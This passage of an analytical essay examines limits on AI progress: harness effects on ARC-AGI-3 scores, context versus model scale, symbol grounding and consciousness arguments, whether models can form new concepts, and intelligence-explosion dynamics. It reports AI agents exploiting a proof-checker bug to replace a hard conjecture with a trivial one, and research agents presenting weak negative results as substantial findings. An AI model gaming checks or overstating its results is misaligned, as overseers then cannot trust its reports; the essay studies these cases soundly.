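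But the headline scores also used different amounts of reasoning. The 62.7 per cent came from the highest setting, "max", while the 99.9 per cent came from "high", two levels lower. ARC Prize published the results for every setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
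| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Extra computation probably doesn't explain these differences. The Provider Adapter cost less at every setting, and Astra used 49 per cent fewer tokens with it on the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that were solved with both harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort on the Standard harness.

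ARC Prize says the Standard harness provides everything a player needs to solve the games. But the harness doesn't keep Astra's private reasoning about what it has seen, except for what Astra puts in its notes. The difference therefore has more to do with preserving interpreted context than with supplying new facts.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the problem in more detail for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with a summary, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and Sol wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

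OpenAI reported only the combined effect of these changes, so it's unclear how much each one contributed. The company also has an interest in showing its models at their best, although ARC Prize's own results for Astra point in the same direction. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, and the Standard harness removes it, so part of the gap may come from testing a model under conditions it wasn't trained for. If so, training it to write better notes could improve its score without any change to the harness.

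Progress between models supports this possibility. On the Standard harness, which lacks the provider's context management, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 62.7 per cent. ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise. Astra invented a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules and its plans. It partly made up for the weaker harness by writing better context for itself.

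News reports often compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, as TNW admits its own coverage did. That comparison changes both the model and the harness. Replacing Sol with Astra on the Standard harness adds 55 points, and then switching to the Provider Adapter adds 37. The split could be very different if the harness changed first, but checking this would require Sol's score on the Provider Adapter for the same games. OpenAI's 25-point gain for Sol can't substitute for that score because it comes from the public set.

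Harnesses matter less on some other tests. *SWE-Nexus* (2026) tested 12 models in three coding harnesses. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 37.8 per cent of the tasks in Claude Code and 29.7 per cent in OpenCode. That 8-point difference is about twice the gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 when both used Claude Code. The best model also changed with the harness, since GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 tied for first in Cline. These harnesses may differ in their instructions and tools as well as in how they manage context, so the differences in scores can't be attributed to context alone.

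On Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, which rewards systems for improving over a series of related tasks, a more elaborate harness brought no benefit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned an average reward of 0.196 when it simply learned from its context and 0.185 inside Claude Code, which cost more. The benchmark covers only six series of tasks and the difference is small, but the result shows that the huge effect on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't extend to every task that involves learning from experience.

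### Why there is no general exchange rate

Context can replace a better model when the answer is already written down and the model only has to find it. When a task requires reasoning about the text, a better model usually gets more from the same context. The model and the context can also improve together. Qiu describes work by Jin and colleagues that trained models to search more effectively and improved their factual answers by 20 to 41 per cent over ordinary retrieval. That gain came from a combination of training, decision-time compute and better evidence, so it can't be attributed to any one of them.

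Even within one task, the amount of context needed to replace a better model can vary. Montgomery and colleagues' formula makes this easy to see. With their constants for arithmetic, the compute bracket is about 0.133 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 0.156 for the 13-billion-parameter one. To match the larger model, the smaller one therefore needs a context bracket about 17.5 per cent higher. The amount of extra context this takes depends on how much the larger model already has, assuming both prompts fit in the window:

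| Larger model's context bracket | Context the smaller model needs to match it |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.39 times as much |
| 0.50 | 1.55 times as much |
| 0.80 | 2.72 times as much |
| 0.90 | no amount is enough |

When both models have little context, a few more examples can make up for having half the parameters. When the larger model already gets nearly all it can from its context, the smaller one can't catch up, because the bracketed term in its formula would have to exceed 1. The exact figures come from two old models and a formula that may be wrong, but any relationship in which context has diminishing returns and the model sets a ceiling will behave similarly.

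Context also has no natural unit. Chinchilla's formula can measure training data in tokens because it assumes they all come from the same mixture of text. But a thousand tokens of context might contain the one fact a doctor needs, a thousand irrelevant facts, or a summary of an hour's reasoning. Qiu therefore thinks the closest thing to a scaling law for context is a separate curve for each way of improving it, such as enlarging a library or adding examples. If some of the gains shrink as models improve, as he expects, an exchange rate measured this year will be unreliable for next year's models.

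The price also depends on use. A library that saves much training can make every answer more expensive, while Astra's context management made its runs cheaper. A fair comparison would run several models on the same tasks with several levels of context, and count the cost of training, searching and answering. It would show how much added context can replace a larger model on those tasks, at those prices. A company could use the result to choose between a larger model and a better search system, but could learn little from it about a problem whose answer nobody has written down.

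## Whether new concepts can be learned from human-made records

A model can't look up an answer that nobody has written down, and it may also lack the concepts it would need to find one. In the 1760s, most chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. A model trained only on their books could learn to explain any fire in terms of phlogiston. The books also recorded that metals gain weight when heated in air, which is odd if something is leaving them. But the model might not be able to work out from those records that burning takes something from the air.

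The philosophical reading of "interpreted context" is that text describes a world its writers have already divided into concepts. A system that learns from text therefore inherits their interpretations and may be unable to make its own.

### A dictionary and an octopus

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer itself. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words. He called this the symbol grounding problem. He proposed connecting a basic set of symbols to things through the senses and building the rest from those.

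The best defence of language models is that people who could see and touch things wrote their training text, so it reflects how the world is arranged. A model that learns to place "orange" between "red" and "yellow" has learned something true about colours without seeing any.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and starts impersonating one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help because it has never connected those words with actual bears or sticks. Bender and Koller concluded that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone.

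Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text. Current models also give sensible advice about bears, because they were trained on far more text than two islanders' messages. But they can do this only because people have written about bears, so we can infer little from it about how they would handle an animal that nobody has described.

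### Lerchner's argument

*The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026) goes further than Harnad and argues that no computation can produce conscious experience. Lerchner is a Google DeepMind researcher, but the paper does not represent the company's views (PPC Land, *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious*, 2026).

He starts from the standard account of what it takes for a machine to carry out a computation. The machine's physical state p changes to p′ under the laws of physics, while the abstract state A changes to A′ under the rules of the program. The machine carries out the computation if a mapping f connects the two:

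f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′

Lerchner asks where f comes from. His argument has five steps:

1. Concepts come from experience. To form the concept "red", a being has to experience many red things and extract what they share. A program can group similar data points, but the centre of the group is only a location in a space of numbers.
2. Physical processes don't come divided into symbols. A transistor can settle at a stable voltage by itself, but somebody has to decide which voltages count as "1". A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real event in the chip, yet it may make no difference to the program.
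3. One physical process can match many computations. The same series of voltages could represent a melody, the melody played backwards or a list of share prices, depending on the key used to read it.
4. Only a being that already has concepts can supply the key. Lerchner calls this being the mapmaker.
5. Computation therefore depends on experience, so it can't be what produces experience.

He compares a computer running a model of the brain to one running a model of photosynthesis, which produces no glucose. Giving the computer a body doesn't change his conclusion. He accepts that sensors can link a robot's symbols to the objects they stand for, which solves part of Harnad's problem, but denies that this link gives the robot any experience. He doesn't restrict consciousness to living things, but thinks an artificial system could have it only because of its physical makeup, not its program.

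The claim that concepts require experience is the easiest to challenge. *Computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the critic Alex Bogdan, who says Lerchner "treats genuine concept possession as if it must already presuppose phenomenal consciousness". Bogdan thinks this risks making the claim true by definition. If a concept is any grouping of cases that supports good predictions, a program may be able to form one without experiencing anything.

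The melody example is also less convincing for a working computer than for a fixed series of voltages. A computer has to respond correctly to inputs it might have received as well as the ones it did, and far fewer mappings meet that requirement. In the 1990s, the philosopher David Chalmers replied similarly to older arguments of this kind. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which defends Lerchner, answers that even a tightly constrained classification is an abstraction, and that a mapmaker has to decide which physical systems belong to it. But while describing a thermostat may require someone to classify its state as "cold", it turns on the heating at 18 degrees whether or not anyone does.

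*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) replies more cautiously that if consciousness depends on how a system's internal causes are organized, then a simulation that really has the same organization would be conscious too. A critic would have to name what the simulation lacks and explain why it matters. This argument leaves open whether consciousness depends on that organization and whether an ordinary computer could have it.

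Lerchner's conclusion is about experience rather than ability, so none of this bears directly on superintelligence. He expects highly capable AI to be a "non-sentient tool". People can combine "red" and "whale" to imagine a flying red whale, and he thinks AI simulates the rules for such combinations flawlessly. His paper is therefore compatible with a machine discovering a new law of physics without experiencing anything.

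### From consciousness to capability

The abstraction barrier hypothesis turns this into a claim about ability. Genewein and colleagues suggest that current models may be superhuman only in speed and memory, because they recombine concepts that people have already extracted from the world. They trace the hypothesis to Lerchner, but the claim that only an experiencing agent can discover new basic concepts is much stronger than his paper's conclusion. That claim needs its own evidence.

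The barrier could exist even if Lerchner is wrong about consciousness. A language model lowers its loss by predicting what people wrote, and a concept none of them used will rarely help it do so. A model trained on writing from the 1760s would be rewarded for writing "phlogiston" where the chemists did. A conscious system trained this way would have the same problem, which a different training method might avoid without consciousness.

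Genewein and colleagues suggest that future systems may have to form concepts directly from raw sensor data and refine them by interacting with the world. This remedy also makes more sense if training is the cause. If discovery required experience, the remedy wouldn't be enough, since Lerchner denies that sensors and a body provide experience. Even a system that could form new concepts would have to check them against reality, and chemical reactions and processes in living cells take the same time however fast the computer is. Genewein and colleagues call this the embodied bottleneck.

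To illustrate the barrier, they imagine a modern model trained on the usual number of tokens, but only on scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics without concepts such as calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

A model trained only on text from long before general relativity and quantum theory would almost certainly fail to discover them, but no person of that period could have done so either. Part of the evidence for general relativity was a small drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers identified in the nineteenth century, and quantum theory grew out of measurements of the light given off by hot objects. The model would lack these observations as well as the concepts, so its failure wouldn't show whether it needed the observations or the concepts. A fairer test would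 be to give it Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's work on falling bodies and see whether it could find Newton's law of gravity, but far too little text survives from that time to train a large language model.

### What would count as a new concept

*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes a sketch that Einstein drew in a 1952 letter to explain how science works. In it, scientists go from experience to basic principles, then deduce consequences they can test. Einstein thought no logical path led from experience to the principles, so scientists had to make an intuitive jump. In *LLMs Can't Jump*, Zahavy argues that language models are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at deduction but can't make that jump.

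The abstraction barrier is hard to test without defining a jump to a new concept, because almost any discovery can look like a recombination of existing ideas afterwards. Newton's theory of gravity combined existing ideas about force, distance and the motion of planets, and a critic could dismiss it for that reason. If people apply this standard only to machines, no result will ever count as evidence against the barrier.

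One workable standard is whether a concept makes the observations shorter to describe. Let L be the length of a description in bits. A new concept is worth having if

L(new concept) + L(data, using it) < L(data, using only old concepts)

Suppose each observation takes 50 bits to describe with the old concepts and 10 bits with a new one, and defining the new concept takes 2,000 bits. For 1,000 observations, the new concept reduces the total from 50,000 bits to 12,000. For 40 observations, it increases the total from 2,000 bits to 2,400. Even a clever learner would therefore have no reason to adopt the concept if it had fewer than 50 observations.

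A shorter description may fit only one set of observations, so it isn't enough by itself. Kepler's laws describe the planets' orbits very well, but Newton's law of gravity also covers tides and falling apples. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* discusses an experiment in which researchers trained a transformer to predict orbits. The model predicted them accurately, but it didn't recover Newton's law when they tested it on the forces involved. It had learned to predict orbits, as Kepler's laws do, without finding a concept that would work elsewhere. The experiment used one fairly small model trained only on orbits, so it's limited evidence about today's largest systems.

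A fair test of the barrier would therefore require the system to form a concept that is missing from its training records, shortens the description of what the system has observed, and works on a kind of problem the concept wasn't formed to solve. The experimenters would also have to avoid supplying the concept through the prompt or the grader. The system wouldn't need to be conscious to meet these conditions.

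### Models that have read only old books

Researchers can test whether a model can form new concepts by withholding a past discovery and seeing whether the model makes it. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on knowledge up to 1911 could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) reports that a project called Machina Mirabilis recently attempted a test of this kind. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) proposes giving an AI system all scientific data up to 1905 and asking it to produce special relativity. The answer would need careful marking, because Hendrik Lorentz had published most of the equations by 1904, and a model could copy them without grasping Einstein's idea that two observers can disagree about which events happen at the same time.

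*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a modern model to forget everything after a given date, such as 1905, doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is connected to the question only through cause and effect. Researchers therefore have to train a model from scratch on old text.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present talkie, the largest model of this kind they knew of. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. Training it took roughly a fifteenth of the compute used for GPT-3 in 2020. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same architecture and amount of compute. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language and number tasks but worse overall. Removing questions that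 would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

One experiment gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few example functions in Python, a programming language from 1991, and then 100 attempts at each of a set of programming problems. The models solved very few, and every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, talkie was shown a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

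Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. Mathematicians knew about those long before 1930, so talkie applied an old concept in an unfamiliar notation. Talkie did generalize, and its results improved slowly with more compute, but this isn't evidence that it learned a new concept.

They suggest harder tests based on inventions made after the cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines, but report no results from them. Turing's paper would make an especially good test. It answered a mathematical question from 1928 and required no new measurements, so a lack of experimental data couldn't explain a model's failure.

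*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports that a model trained on classical Chinese explained modern inventions through inherited concepts. It described the internet in the language of Qing dynasty officials setting manufacturing quotas, and Bitcoin through the Zhou dynasty's rules for ritual jade. These answers prove little about whether the model could learn new concepts, because it received only a word for each invention, with no description of what it does. A Qing official given only the word would also have had to guess.

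Old text also brings practical problems. Talkie contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, so some later writing must have got into its training data. In a discovery test, one modern footnote could reveal the answer. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a way to check for such leaks using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. If a model can recall events from after its cutoff, its training data probably includes later text. Transcription errors in scanned pages also make training less efficient. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent.

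Artificial worlds avoid both problems, because researchers can invent laws that no book describes. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) proposes testing whether a model can infer the rules of an unfamiliar physics, state them formally, make predictions and review its own work. The games in ARC-AGI-3 already test part of this, and GPT-6 Astra's high scores on them show that a system trained largely on human records can discover rules it has never read. But people designed the games for other people to solve, so a player may need only familiar ideas, such as objects, obstacles and goals.

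If a system could find new theories in artificial worlds but not in the real one, the cause might not be a flaw in the system. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* points out that the remaining undiscovered theories may be too complicated or too hard to test, for people as well as machines.

### What recent discoveries show

Recent results in mathematics and science are the best evidence against the barrier, but they differ a great deal in how well others have checked them. Genewein and colleagues list several:

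| Result | Status | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Faster ways to multiply matrices | Can be checked with algebra | A better procedure for a familiar task |
| Proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids | Claimed by OpenAI | An answer to a question people had asked |
| Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers | Proposed, with a version in Lean | An answer to a question people had asked |
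| Disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis about hard computing problems | Candidates only | An answer to a question people had asked |
| New uses for existing drugs | Laboratories have confirmed selected predictions by one system, Co-Scientist | A link between known drugs and known diseases |

A proof in Lean is much more reliable than an ordinary manuscript, although people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. The proof-checking software can also fail. In an experiment described by Genewein and colleagues, AI agents worked on mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. The Next Web reported in October that OpenAI had warned of possible errors in any of its recent mathematical results that lack a formal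 proof.

A correct answer to an old question may not contain a new concept. The drug results don't seem to contain one, since they connect things that already had names. The mathematical proofs are harder to judge. In the 1830s, Évariste Galois worked on an old question about which equations have solutions of a certain form, and his answer helped create the concept of a group, which is now used throughout mathematics. An AI proof might likewise include a definition that turns out to matter more than the theorem. Researchers could look for such a definition by checking whether any in the proof make proofs of other theorems shorter, which would be fairly easy to measure in Lean.

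Much useful scientific work needs no new concepts. In Anthropic's *Vibe physics*, a physicist describes coaching Claude through a difficult calculation about particle collisions whose physics was already "understood in principle". Existing concepts can also lead to major surprises. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives the example of Einstein's equations, which implied in 1917 that the universe couldn't stay the same size. Einstein disliked this and altered them, but Edwin Hubble's observations in 1929 showed that the universe was expanding. A machine that followed the original equations could have predicted the expansion without any new concept. Even if the barrier ruled out the most original discoveries, it would still leave room for many others.

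*Quo Vadis?* (2026) concludes that AI hasn't yet produced a discovery comparable to the most transformative in the history of science. It also cites research suggesting that AI systems form abstract concepts that people can't immediately understand. If so, a model could already contain a new concept that no one has recognized.

In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero that were not apparent in human games, then used sample positions to teach them to four grandmasters. The grandmasters got better at finding AlphaZero's moves. This is strong evidence that a system can form useful new concepts without being conscious, unless AlphaZero is conscious, which few people believe. But AlphaZero learned from its own games, so the result doesn't show that a model can do the same from human records. It suggests that any barrier comes from the training data rather than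 from computation itself.

### Situation perception

In *Situation Perception*, Yuan and Chua (2026) propose that current models lack situation perception, the ability to build, revise and act within internal simulations of possible worlds. It has three parts: predicting what will happen, compressing experience into lasting memory, and choosing actions from which the system can learn something useful. They argue that a system needs all three to become superintelligent.

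Their proposed design closely resembles LeCun's plan for world models. It adds an estimate of the situation, z, which combines the system's memory, current observations and goal, and which the system corrects when a prediction turns out wrong. Yuan and Chua distinguish two kinds of prediction:

P(next z | z) and P(next z | z, do(a))

The left expression gives the chance of each outcome if the system only watches, and the right one gives it if the system takes action a. A falling barometer reading is a good sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down won't cause one. A system that only watched the needle and the weather might not learn that moving the needle has no effect on the weather.

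Yuan and Chua report no experiment but propose three tests: predicting where a dropped apple will go, learning a game without instructions, and recognizing that another person holds a false belief. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that current systems can already do much of what the game test requires, without the design Yuan and Chua consider necessary. This weakens the case for a new architecture but doesn't refute their view, since Astra may have developed something like situation perception through ordinary training.

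Their tests also wouldn't reveal whether a system can form new concepts, because children learn to do all three things using ideas that every adult already has. Memory is the part of the proposal closest to the abstraction barrier. It is supposed to reduce experience to a stable set of reusable concepts, but Yuan and Chua don't explain how a system would recognize that its existing concepts were wrong, as the chemists' were, and that it needed one nobody had given it.

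## Whether these limits would hold back AI that improves AI

The shortage of context that limits today's AI products might matter much less for progress toward superintelligence, especially if AI systems do most of the research. A company that buys a coding assistant may keep many of its records where the assistant can't reach them, but an AI laboratory can give its own research agents nearly all its code, experimental results and internal discussions.

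### Four paths from human-level AI

Genewein and colleagues describe four paths from human-level AI to superintelligence. Developers could keep scaling their present methods or discover a new paradigm. Many human-level agents could form a collective that solves problems no member could solve alone, as a research institute does. The fourth path is recursive improvement, in which AI systems speed up AI research, which helps produce better AI systems that speed it up further. These paths can run in parallel, and progress on one may help the others.

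Genewein and colleagues name a main uncertainty for each path. The right-hand column adds the limit that seems to matter most there:

| Path | Main uncertainty | Most relevant limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | How much capability each increase in scale will bring | Data, along with an architecture that makes good use of more compute |
| New paradigm | When a breakthrough will come, and what new problems it will bring | Architecture and learning methods |
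| Collectives | How large groups of agents will behave | Context, because each agent has to receive and interpret what the others have learned |
| Recursive improvement | Whether progress will explode, fade or do something in between | Data on how to do research, and ways to judge the results |

A collective of AI agents can get around a small context window by giving each agent part of a problem. But one agent's discovery helps the others only if it reaches the agents that need it and they understand why it matters. Of these limits, modality matters least for recursive improvement as long as the research involves only software, though it matters again when the resulting systems have to design engines or run a laboratory.

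### Forethought's case that data would only slow an explosion

Forethought accepts that data shortages could delay the automation of AI research. Examples of code are plentiful, but there are far fewer records of how a good researcher decides what to try. Its argument is mainly about what happens once a company's AI systems can make about as much research progress without people as its researchers could without modern AI. Progress could then accelerate sharply even if the stock of chips grew only slowly. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion.

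Such an explosion wouldn't depend on more data, because better software achieves the same results with less data and compute. Researchers can also reuse data across many experiments. However, Patel and Han's experiments suggest that much of what people call software progress has come from better data, which may get harder to improve once AI systems surpass the people they learned from.

The "human-quality ceiling" is Forethought's term for the best data that developers could easily get from human experts or from things people have built. Developers approach the ceiling when they filter out bad web pages or pay an expert to write a solution. To go beyond it, a system has to create better examples than any it has seen, as AlphaZero did through search. Forethought thinks this will work, because it is easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it, but expects progress to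 be slower. Developers are already close to the ceiling in some fields, and if progress there hasn't slowed, the ceiling may have little effect.

A second problem, the "paradigm tax", comes from how models learn research methods. Today's models learned to work with transformers from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs, not just from the original paper. If AI systems invented a replacement for the transformer, none of this material would exist for it. The systems might then be worse at using their own invention than at using transformers, and could even fall back below the human researchers they had matched. Adding a few AI-written papers to the next training set wouldn't help much, because these systems need many examples. They would have to generate a large and varied collection, which takes time and compute.

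A more sample-efficient system could learn a technique from one good paper, so it wouldn't need the tutorials. Forethought expects AI researchers to develop such a learning method during the intelligence explosion, since human learning shows that it's possible. It also expects the method to work on ordinary jobs, just as an algorithm that trains one network to play chess can train another to play Go, even though the chess network can't play Go itself. On this view, AI could automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, and data shortages probably wouldn't make the explosion take more than twice as long.

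This depends on whether AI systems that learn inefficiently can discover how to learn efficiently. Forethought is unsure whether systems trained from scratch will ever match human sample efficiency. It lists other routes, including better in-context learning and synthetic data, and expects some combination to work. It gives good reasons to search for a solution but doesn't show how long the search would take.

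### Whether an equal handicap preserves acceleration

Forethought argues that these handicaps would slow every stage by roughly the same proportion, so each stage would still be faster than the one before. Suppose a series of equally large improvements would take 12 months, then 9, then 6.75, with each step taking three-quarters as long as the last. The table shows how three kinds of delay would change this:

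| Step | No delay (months) | Every step takes 50% longer | Every step takes 6 months longer | The handicap grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 15.0 | 18.9 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 12.8 | 19.8 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 11.1 | 20.8 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 9.8 | 21.9 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 6.9 | 27.9 |

The claim is correct if every step takes 50 per cent longer. Each step is still a quarter shorter than the one before, so any number of steps takes under 72 months in total, compared with under 48 without the delay.

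With a fixed delay of six months, by contrast, the steps get shorter at first but never take less than six months, so they eventually come at a steady rate. If each step doubled capability, growth would still be exponential, but the growth rate would stop rising. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes the related mathematical point that capability can head towards infinity by a finite date only if the time for each trip around the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero.

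In the last column, the delay makes the first step take 1.5 times as long as it otherwise would, and this multiplier grows by a factor of 1.4 with each later step. That is enough to make every step take longer than the one before.

The paradigm tax might well be a roughly equal handicap at every step, since every new technique would arrive without tutorials, and sample-efficient learning could eventually remove it. Crossing the human-quality ceiling would be more like a single setback. If every step from the third onward took 50 per cent longer, the steps would take 12, 9, 10.1 and 7.6 months, so progress would slow once and then accelerate again. But if research gets harder to evaluate as it moves further beyond human understanding, the handicap could grow. Forethought offers no measurements that would settle whether it would. Forethought also assumes that progress would accelerate without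 the handicap, because an equal handicap can't itself create acceleration.

### Experiments and compute

Physical experiments are the clearest example of a fixed delay. An AI researcher could design a new chip in an afternoon, but a factory would still have to make it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* lists the pace of chip manufacturing and the expansion of electricity grids among the possible limits on AI progress. A software intelligence explosion would avoid much of this physical work because the research would happen inside a data centre. Better robots, new materials and medicines would still require physical tests.

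Experiments on computers take time and resources too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments. Adding a million AI researchers without adding chips would produce many more ideas but leave less compute to test each one.

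New algorithms may also need more training compute before they pay off, as the comparison of LSTMs and transformers suggested. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with this formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

In a simple model, capability equals algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, all in arbitrary units, but efficiency gains only help up to a limit that rises with compute. If compute is 100, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until compute grows. However, developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because compute kept growing, which gave them little reason to look for algorithms that would do well with a fixed amount.

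Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* concedes that scale-dependent algorithms could very plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion, but it counts this as a compute bottleneck rather than a data bottleneck. The claim in the title could therefore be correct even if no explosion ever happened.

### How much AI research the laboratories have automated

Anthropic published several measures of its own automation in June 2026:

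| Measure | Result | Caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025 | Measures the amount of code, not its value |
| Code merged per engineer each day | 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity |
| Staff estimates of their own output | About 4 times what it would be without AI, in March 2026 | From a poll of 130 employees, and Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower |
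| Success in the most open-ended coding sessions | 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months | Claude judged the success |
| Speeding up a small training program | 52 times as fast in April 2026, against 3 times in May 2025 | People set the goal and the score in advance |
| Choosing a better next step than a researcher did | 64% in April 2026, up from 51% in November 2025 | Covers only 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, and Claude was the judge |

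Together, these are good evidence that AI is doing more of the work, but weaker evidence about how much faster the research is going. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now produces so much code that human review has become the constraint inside Anthropic. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project still takes 55 per cent as long, and even instant coding would only halve the time.

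OpenAI's figures have a similar problem, because they mostly measure how much AI its researchers use. A company chart reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026) shows that the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The increase suggests that researchers find AI useful, but doesn't show how much AI has added to their results.

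In Anthropic's most impressive research example, agents had to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one, and they had a clear score: how much of the strong model's lost performance they recovered. Two human researchers recovered 23 per cent in about a week, while the agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

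### When no score says what to try next

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested what happens without such a score. They took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was whether developers could separate and control a model's personality traits by changing its parameters. The other was how to build an alarm that warns when a model for tabular data is becoming less accurate on new data. The team gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 for model use and access to computers for experiments. The agents could also search the web, use helper agents and send drafts to AI reviewers.

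Researchers from the original projects gave the two papers scores of 2 and 1 on the conference's six-point scale, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including large literature searches and hundreds of experiments. They had also started with sensible ideas that resembled the researchers' own early approaches, but gave up on them after small, weak tests. The agent studying personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

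Kirgis and colleagues identify five kinds of failure. Their logs give some indication of whether the cause was missing context, a lack of skill or poor evaluation:

| Failure | What happened | Likely explanation | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor judgement of quality | The agents presented weak negative results as substantial findings | Skill and evaluation, since the AI reviews were critical but too lenient | Whether records of how experts judge such work would have helped |
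| Uncreative responses to criticism | They added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments | Skill, since they had the criticism in their context | Whether they lacked ideas or were too committed to an approach |
| Failure to start again | One tried six approaches in 14 hours, then never changed direction | Skill, though the task required a paper | Whether they would have restarted if they could have submitted nothing |
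| Poor use of resources | Both left more than half of the model budget unspent | Skill, since they could check the budget at any time | Why they misjudged what they could do in the time |
| Forgotten instructions | Both papers exceeded the page limit | Context, because the harness condensed earlier messages | How much a better harness would help |

More context might also have helped the agents, which didn't have a laboratory's private discussions or records of failed experiments. The researchers also deliberately gave them no hints about promising approaches. But the AI reviews had already identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, and more documents might not have fixed the agents' failure to act on them. Researchers could test the effect of context directly by giving the same model the same questions again, with and without the original team's notes.

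The role of evaluation is harder to judge. The AI reviewer built into the system never accepted a draft, but both papers were bad, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reviewer can tell good research from bad or just rejects everything. If it can tell them apart, developers could use it to train better research agents.

To check whether the harness was to blame, the team repeated the experiment on tabular data with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. Sol found a better dataset but made most of the same mistakes, and used up its budget in just over two days. The team had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the original harness, which was a small test of recursive improvement. Fable made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them seemed to fix the underlying problems.

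Two research questions are too few to establish a general limit. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway superintelligence is imminent. Developers have since released stronger models. Still, the contrast with Anthropic's experiment suggests that agents do much better when they can measure whether an idea is working with a clear score. The two experiments differed in many other ways, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the score.

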